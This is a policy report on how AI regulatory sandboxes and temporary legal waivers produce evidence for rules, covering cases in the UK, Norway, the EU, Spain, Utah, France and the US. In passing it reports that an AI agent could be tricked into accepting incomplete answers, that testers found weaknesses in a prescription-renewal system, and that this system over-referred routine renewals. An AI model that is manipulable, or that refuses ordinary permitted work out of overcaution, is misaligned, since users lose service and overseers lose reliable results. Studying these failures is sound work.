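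The subjects were also familiar before testing began. In 2025, respondents to the engagement paper asked for clarity about senior managers' duties, raised the treatment of vulnerable customers and the problem of secretive suppliers, and suggested adding AI failures to firms' plans for keeping services running. The FCA covered much the same areas a year later. The live tests may have given it better examples, especially of how firms monitor a system after launch, but it did not need them to choose the topics.

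### Did Parliament prompt the publication?

The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises financial policy, had asked for something very similar. Its inquiry began on 3 February 2025 and its report was published on 20 January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). The Committee accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving firms more AI guidance* (2026) lists the main recommendations. The Committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI. It also wanted tests of how firms would cope with market shocks caused by AI, and faster supervision of the technology companies many firms depend on.

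The Committee published the authorities' replies on 16 April. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the criticism that they were taking a "wait and see" approach to AI (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*). The FCA cited its contact with firms, its sandboxes and its live tests as evidence that it was already acting. It therefore had a reason to emphasise AI Live Testing as a source for its October examples, regardless of how much the tests had contributed.

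The FCA agreed to share examples of best practice, which Computer Weekly describes as in line with the recommendations. When it named the second cohort, the FCA said it would publish a report on good and poor practice later in 2026. Latham & Watkins also dates the FCA's promise of further guidance to after the Committee's report.

The timing of the FCA's publication fits the Committee's request better than it fits the live tests. The FCA published in October, ten weeks before the Committee's deadline. If it had waited until it had evaluated the tests, it would have missed the deadline by up to three months. Two of the publication's three areas, consumers and accountability, also match the rules the Committee had named.

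The FCA might have published some examples even without pressure from Parliament, perhaps alongside its evaluation in 2027. It had begun to test systems with firms before the Committee reported, and in September 2025 it had said that the findings might feed into its publications. Firms also wanted to know how existing rules applied to AI. Most likely, the Committee brought the publication forward and helped to decide its scope, while the FCA's contact with firms supplied most of the detail.

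The FCA did not give the Committee quite what it had requested, saying that AI called for an approach that had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance". A set of examples is easier to update than formal guidance, and the FCA revised the page on 1 December. But examples can also leave firms unsure what to do in situations they don't cover.

Firms may treat the examples as rules anyway. Linklaters warned in its account of the Committee's report that firms would effectively have to treat any new AI guidelines as rules, which would make the existing rules more complex. After the examples appeared, Latham & Watkins advised clients to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and to be ready to show supervisors how they met the FCA's expectations. An example from one bank's test could therefore influence many firms that had no part in it, so it is important to know how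 typical that bank was.

The FCA also set out its expectations on AI agents without waiting for the evaluation. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The second cohort's tests, including payments by AI agents, were due to continue until the end of the year. The staff who wrote the expectations may have known how those tests were going, but other firms received the advice before any public account of the evidence. If the FCA later revises its expectations and cites the evaluation, it will be much easier to see how the tests influenced them.

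### Singapore kept its trials and its supervision apart

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has also worked with banks on AI. In 2018 it published general principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and banks needed a practical way to apply them. Its Veritas project, which began in 2019, tested a way of assessing AI systems, whereas firms in the FCA's scheme test particular products.

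Under the project's fairness method, a firm describes the system's purpose, checks its data and models for bias, measures which groups the system puts at a disadvantage, justifies any use of personal characteristics, and reviews the results over time. Participants tried the method on credit scoring and customer marketing, where a model can disadvantage a group even if nobody intended it. The trials led to published methods and then to a voluntary software toolkit, with a second version in 2023.

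MAS drew its supervisory expectations from a different exercise, a 2024 review of how selected banks managed the risks of their AI models. It published its observations that December in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. In November 2025 it consulted on guidelines that built on the review and covered AI risk management across the financial sector.

Singapore's documents are easier to trace to their evidence than the FCA's examples. The cooperative trials produced tools that firms could choose to use, and the review of banks informed the proposed guidelines. A reader who doubts a proposal can compare it with what MAS reported seeing at the banks. This check is limited because MAS chose which banks to review and what to report, and the guidelines also reflect its own judgement about how much risk to accept. The Veritas toolkit can help a bank measure how unequally a credit model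 treats two groups, but the bank still has to decide how much inequality it can justify.

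## Do sandboxes outside finance produce lessons that others can use?

Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, publishes an exit report on every project in its AI sandbox. Outsiders can therefore read what it learned from each project, whereas the FCA has yet to publish its evaluation of AI Live Testing. The Norwegian sandbox dates from 2020, takes about four projects a year, and had completed 16 by the end of 2024. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, so other European authorities can compare its conclusions with their own.

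The main study of the sandbox is Paul and Åm's *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (2025). They analysed seminar transcripts and the project plans and exit reports up to February 2025, and interviewed three Datatilsynet officials. They did not interview the participants, so the study shows how the regulator sees its sandbox. Officials have reason to praise their own scheme, so the difficulties they admitted are stronger evidence than the successes they described.

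### How Norway chooses its projects

Datatilsynet lobbied for the sandbox, prompted partly by a visit to England and talks with the ICO, which ran its own. It received 25 applications in the first round and 21 in the second, and accepted four each time. Applicants must offer something of public value and ask questions that matter to others too. One official called this "helping many by helping one" and said that a company whose question is relevant only to itself should get ordinary advice instead.

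Projects normally last three to six months. A project manager spends about half their time on each, usually with two colleagues, such as a lawyer and a technologist. The authority gives advice but waives no rules, and applicants must agree to be open about the results. Of the 16 projects, 13 involved public services directly or in part. Officials said they had not intended this, but large public bodies have the staff and experience to make strong applicants.

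### From a university's question to an exit report

In 2024 the authority prioritised generative AI and accepted a project from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The university wanted to know what privacy law requires of a public organisation that uses Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an assistant built into Office software.

The project team mapped 15 typical administrative processes and examined three: gathering information for white papers, writing meeting notes, and handling cases by email. It favoured tasks that other public bodies also perform. Fifteen staff members then received full access to Copilot, which could read the same internal documents and emails as they could.

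Participants carefully tidied their files first, but problems remained. For example, if a student emailed to ask for special exam arrangements because of an illness, Copilot could process the student's health data without the student's consent. Copilot could also create sensitive information that nobody had written down, for instance by assessing the feelings of people in a meeting.

In its exit report, Datatilsynet recommended that organisations specify Copilot's consequences for privacy, map the data they hold, and set clear limits on the tasks they give it. NTNU decided not to deploy the system fully.

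These lessons should transfer well, because any public body that buys the same product will face similar problems. But Paul and Åm do not trace any later guidance to the project. They report more generally that lessons from the sandbox appear in the memos Datatilsynet submits when the government consults on new laws, but they do not identify a law that changed as a result. The exit report is therefore the clearest product of the NTNU project, and other organisations have to find it and apply it themselves.

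In other exit reports, Datatilsynet answers narrower legal questions. In a project on software that sorts and archives correspondence, it concluded that a legal ground for using AI to archive letters does not necessarily allow the software to keep learning from them. In a project on a tool that tracks pupils' performance, it concluded that schools' legal duty to educate was not enough to justify the tool, since schools could arguably meet that duty without it. Lawyers in other organisations could reuse the reasoning from either project.

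### Helping a firm and policing it

Datatilsynet was known as a strict regulator. In 2020 it banned Norway's Covid contact-tracing app for breaking data protection law. In the sandbox, officials instead described themselves as partners who look for solutions. They stressed that the projects were not compliance checks, that their advice was not binding, and that participants were still responsible for obeying the law.

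The two roles conflicted when a project lacked a sufficient legal basis. NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, wanted a tool to help manage sick leave, but Datatilsynet concluded that the law gave NAV insufficient grounds to process the data and recommended a clear legal mandate. An official who worked on the case said that whenever they met legal barriers to innovation, they would take up the issue, for example by pressing the ministry for a change in the law. Paul and Åm point out that the barrier was the data protection law that Datatilsynet exists to enforce.

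In another case, the Norwegian Police University College was testing PrevBot, a system meant to detect adults grooming children in online chatrooms. One official thought it could prevent serious crime but could also become a tool for mass surveillance. Datatilsynet found no legal basis for processing live chatroom conversations to train the model. Its assessment of whether the police could use past criminal cases ran to 10 to 12 pages, and officials described it as closer to "do it this way" than to a yes or no.

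Despite the partnership, Datatilsynet told NAV, the police college and the designers of the school tool that their legal grounds were weak. A greater risk is that officials, who need participants' trust to hear about problems at all, may be tempted to play down their concerns in public, as Paul and Åm warn. Datatilsynet can still investigate a former participant, but one official thought this unlikely because it has so few resources for inspections.

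The sandbox also competes with enforcement for staff. In 2023 Datatilsynet had 68 employees, who handled more than 4,200 new cases and carried out 119 inspections. Four simultaneous projects would occupy about 12 employees part-time. State funding rose from 3 million kroner in 2020 to 9.2 million in 2022, when it became permanent, but an official said the authority still had to pass up enforcement cases to run the sandbox.

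Officials hoped the sandbox would improve enforcement by teaching them what to ask during inspections, but they gave no example of this happening. They were also frustrated that they could not follow up on finished projects. NAV is large and politically influential, yet apparently nobody had acted on the recommendation to change the law by the time of the study.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

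The AI Act will make sandboxes much more common. Each member state must set one up or share one with other states, and firms take part voluntarily. The scheme is mainly for companies developing high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses credit. Its stated aims include legal certainty, innovation, faster access to the market and "evidence-based regulatory learning", meaning that authorities should use what they find to improve how they apply and revise the rules.

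The original deadline for governments to set up sandboxes under the EU AI Act was 2 August 2026. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) examined public information on preparations in June 2025 and found only Spain's sandbox running. Five countries were actively preparing one, four had stated firm intentions, and 16 had published no detailed plans. The count leaves out Greece. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave governments another year.

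The Omnibus also delayed the duties that the sandboxes are meant to help firms meet. According to Buscemi and colleagues in *MARLA*, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. A national sandbox that opens on its deadline will have four months before the first duties apply. If its projects take as long as Norway's, it will complete at most one round in that time. The companies that need guidance first may have to comply before there are many exit reports to learn from.

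If participants follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities may not fine them under the AI Act, but they remain bound by the law and can be liable for harm to others. They also receive an exit report, which other authorities must take "positively into account" when they assess the system. This should speed up the assessment, although the report does not certify that the system complies.

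The EU AI Act's rules on who can read exit reports are much more restrictive than Norway's. Under the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, may see a report only if the company agrees. A report can be published only if both the company and the national authority explicitly agree. A company whose system failed its tests has reason to refuse, so the published reports may make compliance look easier than it is.

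Annual reports could fill part of this gap. The Commission's draft rules for sandboxes would require authorities to publish them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation*. The reports can describe a failure without naming the company, though a summary that hides the product may also omit the detail another developer needs.

### From one case to a European rule

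A lesson from a sandbox has to pass through several bodies before it can change a rule for the whole EU:

1. The national authority and the company finish the tests, and the authority writes the exit report.
2. The national authority compares its projects, reports on them each year, and may issue national guidance.
3. The Commission's AI Office and the AI Board look for patterns across countries. The Commission can then revise its guidelines or detailed rules, or propose an amendment to the Act.

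A firm may change its tests within days or weeks, but national guidance can take months and European standards or legislation can take years. In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) argue that one company's experience is too weak a signal to justify changing the law, so national authorities, standards bodies and the AI Office must first combine evidence from many companies.

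An early pilot shows how a lesson could get lost. It was run by EUSAiR, an EU-funded project that helps countries prepare their sandboxes. Covenance, an Italian start-up, took part with an AI agent that helps organisations write data protection impact assessments, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. EUSAiR's legal experts acted as the national authority, and the Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology ran the tests.

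The testers compared the start-up's US language model with a European one in English, French and Italian. They also checked whether users could trick the agent into accepting incomplete answers. The models performed differently across languages, and the agent was initially vulnerable to such tricks. The start-up, Covenance, added safeguards and decided to test every language it planned to offer. It also stopped assuming it could soon switch to the European model.

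The more useful lesson for regulators was that Covenance had to pay the computing costs of running the models, which limited the number of tests. If this happens in other sandboxes, authorities will learn most about systems whose owners can afford thorough testing. Shared infrastructure might solve the problem, but only the Commission or national governments could provide it for everyone. Buscemi and colleagues warn in *MARLA* that without a clear route to higher authorities, the finding would remain "an anecdote in a single exit report". They describe how EUSAiR would pass it to the AI Office, but report no change in the rules.

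Tests can also produce useful findings that no one has a duty to report. The same paper describes a test, outside any sandbox, of a customer service chatbot at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg. Bank staff wrote more than 100 test questions covering 11 characteristics, such as age and country of origin. The researchers found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot's safety filters sometimes rejected a question linked to one community and accepted a similar question linked to another. The bank decided to adjust the chatbot. Other banks' chatbots may have the same fault, but the AI Act requires formal reporting mainly for serious incidents, so those banks might never hear of the finding.

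### Why the lessons may not travel

Staff shortages could keep a sandbox from producing lessons in the first place. A national authority needs people who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and it has to work with other regulators whose laws cover the same system. Even EUSAiR had no GDPR specialists available for the Covenance tests, so the testers wrote their own examples and assumed the right answers. A small authority that runs a few projects may struggle to do better.

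National authorities may also interpret the Act differently. Marcelin (2026) warns in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament, that one authority could accept a method for checking bias that another rejects, and that firms could then choose the more lenient sandbox. Ahern adds that advice given in a sandbox could conflict with the European standards that most firms will eventually follow. The Commission can prevent some of this with common rules. It published a draft in December 2025, and the rules were still a draft according to a 2026 paper on software for sandbox testing.

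Ahern also doubts that enough companies will want to take part. They would have to show regulators their trade secrets and possibly their mistakes, without receiving a certificate. A company that follows an approved European standard, by contrast, is legally presumed to comply. Large firms can pay for private tests and legal advice instead.

So far, sandboxes have had more applicants than places. Norway's first two rounds attracted 46 applications for eight places, and Spain received 44 for 12. But public bodies, which have fewer commercial secrets than private firms, took most of the Norwegian places. Spain's applicants had no finished European standards to follow instead. Demand could fall once standards give companies a more direct route to compliance.

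Even with many cases, authorities may be unable to compare them. One project might test a recruitment tool for bias between men and women, while another tests a similar tool for bias between age groups, using a different measure. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that stores results from different tests in one format. In the Covenance pilot, the software handled two tests and contributed to the exit report. The pilot showed that the format works for one product, but the larger task is to compare results across many products and countries.

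A common format also cannot provide results from tests that nobody ran. Buscemi and colleagues note that a company that influences the choice of tests can make its system look good by leaving out the difficult ones. Their software records which tests were chosen so that the authority can see the gaps, but this leaves open who should choose them.

EU governments have begun to address some of these problems for sandboxes in every field. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on common principles for sandboxes. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states have since agreed to it, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The recommendation is not binding, but it advises governments on how to collect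 and analyse results and encourages joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes.

### Spain's pilot and its guides

Spain did not wait for common rules. Its first call for applications ran from late December 2024 to 30 January 2025, and testing opened on 3 April. The organisers chose 12 high-risk systems from different sectors so that the pilot would teach regulators as much as possible. The 12 included:

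- tools for assessing credit risk and transcribing emergency calls;
- age verification and facial recognition systems;
- software for checking job applications and matching freelancers with projects;
- an early-warning system for incidents in crowds;
- a system to protect data flows in electricity distribution;
- an automated telephone service for monitoring patients.

The data protection agency and the medicines regulator also took part, which gave the pilot some of the expertise missing from the Covenance tests. But the organisers had only one or two examples of most uses, as in the FCA's live tests.

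Marcelin reports that the pilot enabled AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, to publish guidelines in December 2025, eight months after testing began. Spain's route to general advice was much quicker and clearer than Norway's. However, the Spanish government had planned from the start to publish technical guides and a report on best practice, so the pilot does not explain why Spain wrote the guides, though it may have shaped what they recommend.

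To judge how much Spain's pilot added, outsiders would need to know which test led to which recommendation. That may be hard to establish because Spain's rules promise participants permanent confidentiality for their business secrets and the data they supply. Spain offers general lessons with less of the underlying evidence than Norway, where readers can follow the reasoning in each case but have to draw the general lessons themselves.

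The Spanish guides also appeared before the European standards and the Commission's final rules on sandboxes. They give companies something to work with early, but Spain may have to revise them. A revision that explained which advice had failed in practice would be useful evidence for other countries.

### The UK's AI Airlock for medical devices

A sandbox for a single sector avoids some of these problems, because its products fall under the same law and the same regulator. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) launched the AI Airlock in spring 2024 to study AI that counts as a medical device. It named five products for the pilot in December 2024:

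- Lenus Stratify, which predicts which patients with chronic lung disease are at risk of serious illness;
- a Philips tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report;
- SmartGuideline, which answers clinicians' questions using national medical guidelines;
- OncoFlow, which helps to plan cancer care;
- a service that monitors other AI products in hospitals for signs of declining performance.

The pilot ran until April 2025, and a second phase took on seven more products. The subjects included how to detect text that a model has invented, how to explain an output to a clinician, and how to monitor a product in use. Standard medical device tests were not designed for these problems. A radiology summary can be fluent and almost entirely correct but mention a tumour that is not there, and an average accuracy score could hide that mistake.

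The law on medical devices changed soon after the pilot, but not because of it. From 16 June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain had stronger duties to monitor devices already on the market. Ministers had put the regulations imposing these duties to Parliament in October 2024, before the MHRA named the five products.

The Airlock could more plausibly influence later rules. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare, and it intended the Airlock's findings to inform that work. The commission also draws on clinicians, companies and patients, so its advice could match the Airlock's findings without being based on them.

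## What happens when a temporary change in the law is used as an experiment?

Norway's sandbox gave advice but waived no rules, so Datatilsynet could only study AI systems doing what the law already allowed. If only a licensed clinician may renew a prescription, for example, nobody can study how an AI system renews prescriptions for real patients until someone lifts the rule. Lawmakers can suspend such a rule for a fixed time, or allow a practice they normally forbid, and collect data while the change lasts. They then decide whether to drop the change, extend it or make it permanent.

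Any early launch produces data too. A temporary law is an experiment only if its design could show that the change was a mistake, and that depends on four conditions:

- Before the start, lawmakers choose what to measure and what result would count as success. Otherwise, whoever runs the trial can pick the figure that looks best.
- The trial compares the new practice with something else, usually the old one.
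- Someone with no stake in the result evaluates it.
- The change ends on a set date unless lawmakers act again. By then companies have customers and public bodies have bought equipment, so a trial without a firm end tends to continue by default.

### Utah's chatbot law

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree with a company, and with the agency that regulates the company's field, to set a state rule aside for up to 12 months at a time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief Process* also lists milder relief, such as capped penalties and periods in which a company can correct a breach without immediate punishment. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main reason for these agreements is to gather evidence on whether a rule needs updating. Only the legislature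 or the responsible agency can change the rule. The Utah Legislature requires the office to report its findings, and any laws it recommends, before 30 November each year.

The office started with mental health chatbots. Its first applicant when it opened in July 2024 was ElizaChat, a start-up with an app for young people (TechBuzz, 2024). The office held public feedback sessions in October, and TechBuzz reported the office's agreement with ElizaChat on 2 December. In 2025 the legislature passed H.B. 452, which limits what a mental health chatbot may do with personal information and requires it to disclose that it is AI.

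Utah studied the subject before it legislated, but the waiver cannot have contributed much. The legislature meets from January to early March, so the waiver agreement was at most about three months old when the session ended. Legislators could learn from what companies and the public had told the office, but not from a completed trial.

### Letting an AI system renew prescriptions

Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors, signed an agreement with Utah in October 2025. The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), allowed the company's AI system, for 12 months, to renew prescriptions for Utah residents. The state agreed not to enforce its licensing rules against the company for these renewals, or its conduct rules against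 doctors merely because their names were on them. The contract waived no federal law, and patients kept their right to sue.

Patients prove their identity, photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and answer questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy data network. It then either approves a refill for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

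The contract loosened supervision in phases. Doctors would approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they would review every decision afterwards, and from then on they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The service went live in January 2026, and in May the state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

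The 97% may be too high. The second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the score but not lower it. Reviewing the other 91% might have turned up problems that the first doctor missed. At the same rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would remain in doubt after the second review.

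Doctors agreed that 69% of the cases the system passed to them needed a doctor, and thought it had been overly cautious with the other 31%. The AI office welcomed this caution in a new system, according to a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. That would reduce unnecessary referrals but might let through some cases that need a doctor.

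### Was 91% a pass?

Doctronic's contract named the measures for the first phase, including how often doctors agreed with the system. It set no targets for them, so the contract doesn't establish whether 91% was good enough. Two later Utah pilots do have pass marks. In one, Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. In the other, Nolla Health's app prescribes acne treatments to new patients.

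| Pilot | Doctor approves before issue | Doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (original contract) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | No figure |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next stage, covering 500 patients | At least 95% |

The figures for Legion and Nolla's 95% threshold come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office also requires that Nolla's system miss none of its mandatory safety stops. Doctronic's 91% would fall below both thresholds, while its 97% would meet Nolla's but not Legion's. The pilots may define agreement differently, but the comparison shows why a regulator needs to set both the measure and the pass mark before any results come in.

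The original design also had too few cases, since 250 renewals spread across the 191 medicines on Doctronic's list would have averaged little more than one per drug. The office has since changed the contract so that each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions before doctors stop approving renewals in advance. It also removed butalbital, which treats headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. These changes make the pilot safer and its evidence stronger.

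Another change, to the scope of data collection, is harder to defend. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a progress report, on the page for its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it and the company had made the change "by mutual agreement". They put core safety measures first and left economic and health outcomes for later. That order is sensible for patients, but deciding it jointly gave the company being tested a say in what evidence the state would see and when.

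### What the renewal pilot could not measure

At launch, officials promised to track whether patients got refills on time and kept taking their medicine, along with safety, satisfaction, workload and cost (Medical Economics, 2026). About three months in, the office reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Patients and pharmacists had described advantages such as service in several languages and at any hour. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

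Agreement between the system and a doctor is weak evidence of what happens to the patient. The doctors judged each renewal on information the system had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they might not have known anything was missing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, weighing the benefits against how little information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions (*Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

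The AI system should be compared with ordinary care, but Utah's pilot was not designed to do that. Doctronic claims in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI system might be more careful than the practice it replaces. Utah could have tested this by randomly assigning willing patients to the AI system or an ordinary clinic, then comparing side effects and missed doses. The results so far include no comparison group. People who choose an AI service may also be younger or healthier than other patients, so a later comparison with the general population would need to account for those differences.

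Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the cases at first, so the evaluation was not independent. The AI office has since begun an independent review. It also audits the companies itself, but it chose the pilots, and one of its three stated objectives is to foster innovation.

### Doctors' objections

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It objected on medical grounds that a refill is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or check for new drug interactions, and patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

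The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. This was a good answer about the risk to patients in April, but in the later phases renewals would reach pharmacies before a doctor had seen them. The state said that the system would have to prove safe in each phase before the next could begin, and that doctors would still review renewals soon after issue in the second phase and a random sample in the third. But the first phase can test only the system's judgement, because the doctor's check prevents the harm that an unsupervised system might cause.

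Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, also supported suspension, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford thought the contract was unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injured a patient. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted product without facing the original level of scrutiny. Doctronic has said it hopes to add more drugs, possibly including injectable ones.

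The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June record that James Sutton, a physician assistant on the board, objected that the discussion had begun with how to do this instead of whether to do it. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group, which now gives feedback on new proposals. The office also says that outside evaluators will vet future applications. So far, the dispute has most clearly affected how Utah approves pilots. The legislature still has to decide what the law on prescriptions should be.

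### From renewals to first prescriptions

Seven months after launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase. By October, Utah had nevertheless allowed Nolla's AI system to issue initial prescriptions, which is a bigger step because the system has to assess a condition that no clinician has diagnosed. The state had little or no experience with AI prescribing without advance review when it allowed this.

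The acne pilot partly makes up for this by limiting what can go wrong. Adults send photographs of their faces and answer set questions, and the system chooses from approved topical treatments. The pilot excludes severe acne, pregnant or breastfeeding patients, and oral drugs such as isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions daily after the system has issued them, and finally checks a weekly sample. The AI office's own account of such pilots differs in places, with two doctors approving each early prescription and at least 10% of cases sampled monthly in the last stage. Nolla reported before the pilot that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, above the 95% pass mark. The pass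 mark can still catch a system that gets worse in real use, but the system can pass without improving on the result the company had already reported.

A state waiver also cannot settle questions of federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might count as a medical device and need federal approval. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the earlier renewal pilot. If the FDA did intervene, it could end a pilot before Utah had its results.

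Utah does best on the end date. Nolla's pilot runs until 5 October 2027, and if the office does nothing, the old rule applies again. Doctronic's first term ran out in October 2026, and any continuation needed a new decision. But Doctronic's contract allowed one extension of up to a year, and the office now says it may grant two, so a 12-month pilot could last three years. By then, many patients might depend on it.

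### France's video surveillance trial

France put its trial, and the trial's end date, into an Act of Parliament. The law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed software to analyse live images from cameras and drones at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. The software could look for eight things:

- abandoned objects;
- weapons;
- people or vehicles going the wrong way;
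- entry into a closed area;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- crowd movements;
- dangerous crowding;
- fires.

The law banned facial recognition and required a person to check each alert before anyone acted on it. It also required a report from an evaluation committee, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior member of France's highest administrative court.

The committee's report, made public in January 2025, found that results varied with the type of event, the operator and the position of the cameras. The software did well at spotting entry into closed areas and movement in the wrong direction, both of which are easy to define. Results on crowding were mixed, partly because the software had trouble counting very large numbers of people, a serious weakness in a tool meant for the Olympics. It did badly at detecting abandoned objects. At the national railway company, SNCF, it raised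 270 such alerts. About 62% were false and only 21 were useful, so staff had to check roughly 13 alerts for each useful one.

The evidence supported keeping the software for two or three uses and dropping or redesigning others. But the law did not set the accuracy each use had to reach, so even an independent and thorough evaluator would have had no agreed standard for telling Parliament that a use had failed. The trial also did not compare similar events with and without the software, so it could not show whether operators would have noticed the same problems on their screens anyway.

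Support for an extension also came before the evaluation. Laurent Nuñez, then head of the Paris police, told members of parliament in September 2024 that he favoured one. In early 2025 the government added an extension to a bill on transport security, and Parliament passed it. It covered the whole trial, not only the uses that had worked. The Constitutional Council struck the extension down on 24 April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. This procedural ruling did not settle questions of privacy or performance. The government then put a new extension, to the end of 2027, into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. Because the trial had an end date, ministers at least had to return to Parliament for each extension, and opponents could quote the committee's figures there.

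### Why the FDA ended its precertification pilot

The FDA had the opposite problem in an earlier pilot on medical software. It planned a reasonable comparison but had no power to suspend the law.

The FDA normally reviews a medical device before it goes on sale, and some later changes need another review. This process suits a hip implant better than software that is updated every few weeks. In 2017 the agency proposed assessing the company as well as the product. A company that could show a strong record in areas such as patient safety and cybersecurity would get a shorter review for its software, or perhaps none for low-risk products. It would then monitor the software's performance after launch. The FDA chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche.

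In 2019 the FDA set out a plan to test the idea against its ordinary reviews. Staff would check whether the shorter review would have given them enough information about products they had already assessed. For new products, they would try the company assessment and shorter review within an existing approval route. This gave the pilot the comparison that Utah's lacked, but the FDA was still judging its own scheme.

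Legal limits then hampered the pilot. The FDA still had to meet its duties under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and three senators had asked in 2018 whether it had authority for the scheme at all. Few products suited the approval route it had to use, and it could not require companies to supply everything a new approach might need. In its final report in September 2022, the agency concluded that it could not put the approach into practice under its existing powers and that a new system would need legislation, and it ended the pilot without a new system in place.

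The pilot did not produce the result its designers wanted, but it usefully showed that the obstacle was in the statute, which better testing could not fix. That December, Congress let manufacturers get advance approval for planned changes to a device, which deals with part of the software problem. The new provision still requires a review of each product and does not provide for certifying companies.

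### The UK's AI Growth Lab

In October 2025, the UK government proposed a more general power to relax rules. In its AI Growth Lab, companies would test AI products under supervision while the government or a regulator temporarily modified particular rules. A lab able to modify statutes would go much further than the FCA's sandbox, which can waive the regulator's own rules but not an Act of Parliament. The government suggested fields including healthcare, transport and professional services, and ruled out relaxing protections such as consumer rights, safety and workers' rights.

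The government took evidence on the plan until 2 January 2026. It asked whether a central body or individual regulators should run the lab, and how successful changes could become permanent. At that stage the lab was a proposal that needed new legal powers, and it had run no trials.

A quick route to permanent reform would help companies avoid the gap that Utah's participants face if their waivers run out before legislators act. But it would also give outsiders less time to examine the results. If the government chooses that route, Parliament could require publication of each trial's pass mark, comparison and evaluator before the first company starts.

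## How does the testing done by AI safety institutes reach the rules?

Utah's AI office can demand data from Doctronic because it gives the company a temporary exemption. Most AI safety institutes can't offer companies anything similar or compel them to cooperate, so they usually need a company's permission to test its models. If a test finds something alarming, another body has to decide what to do about it.

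### Who can compel a test

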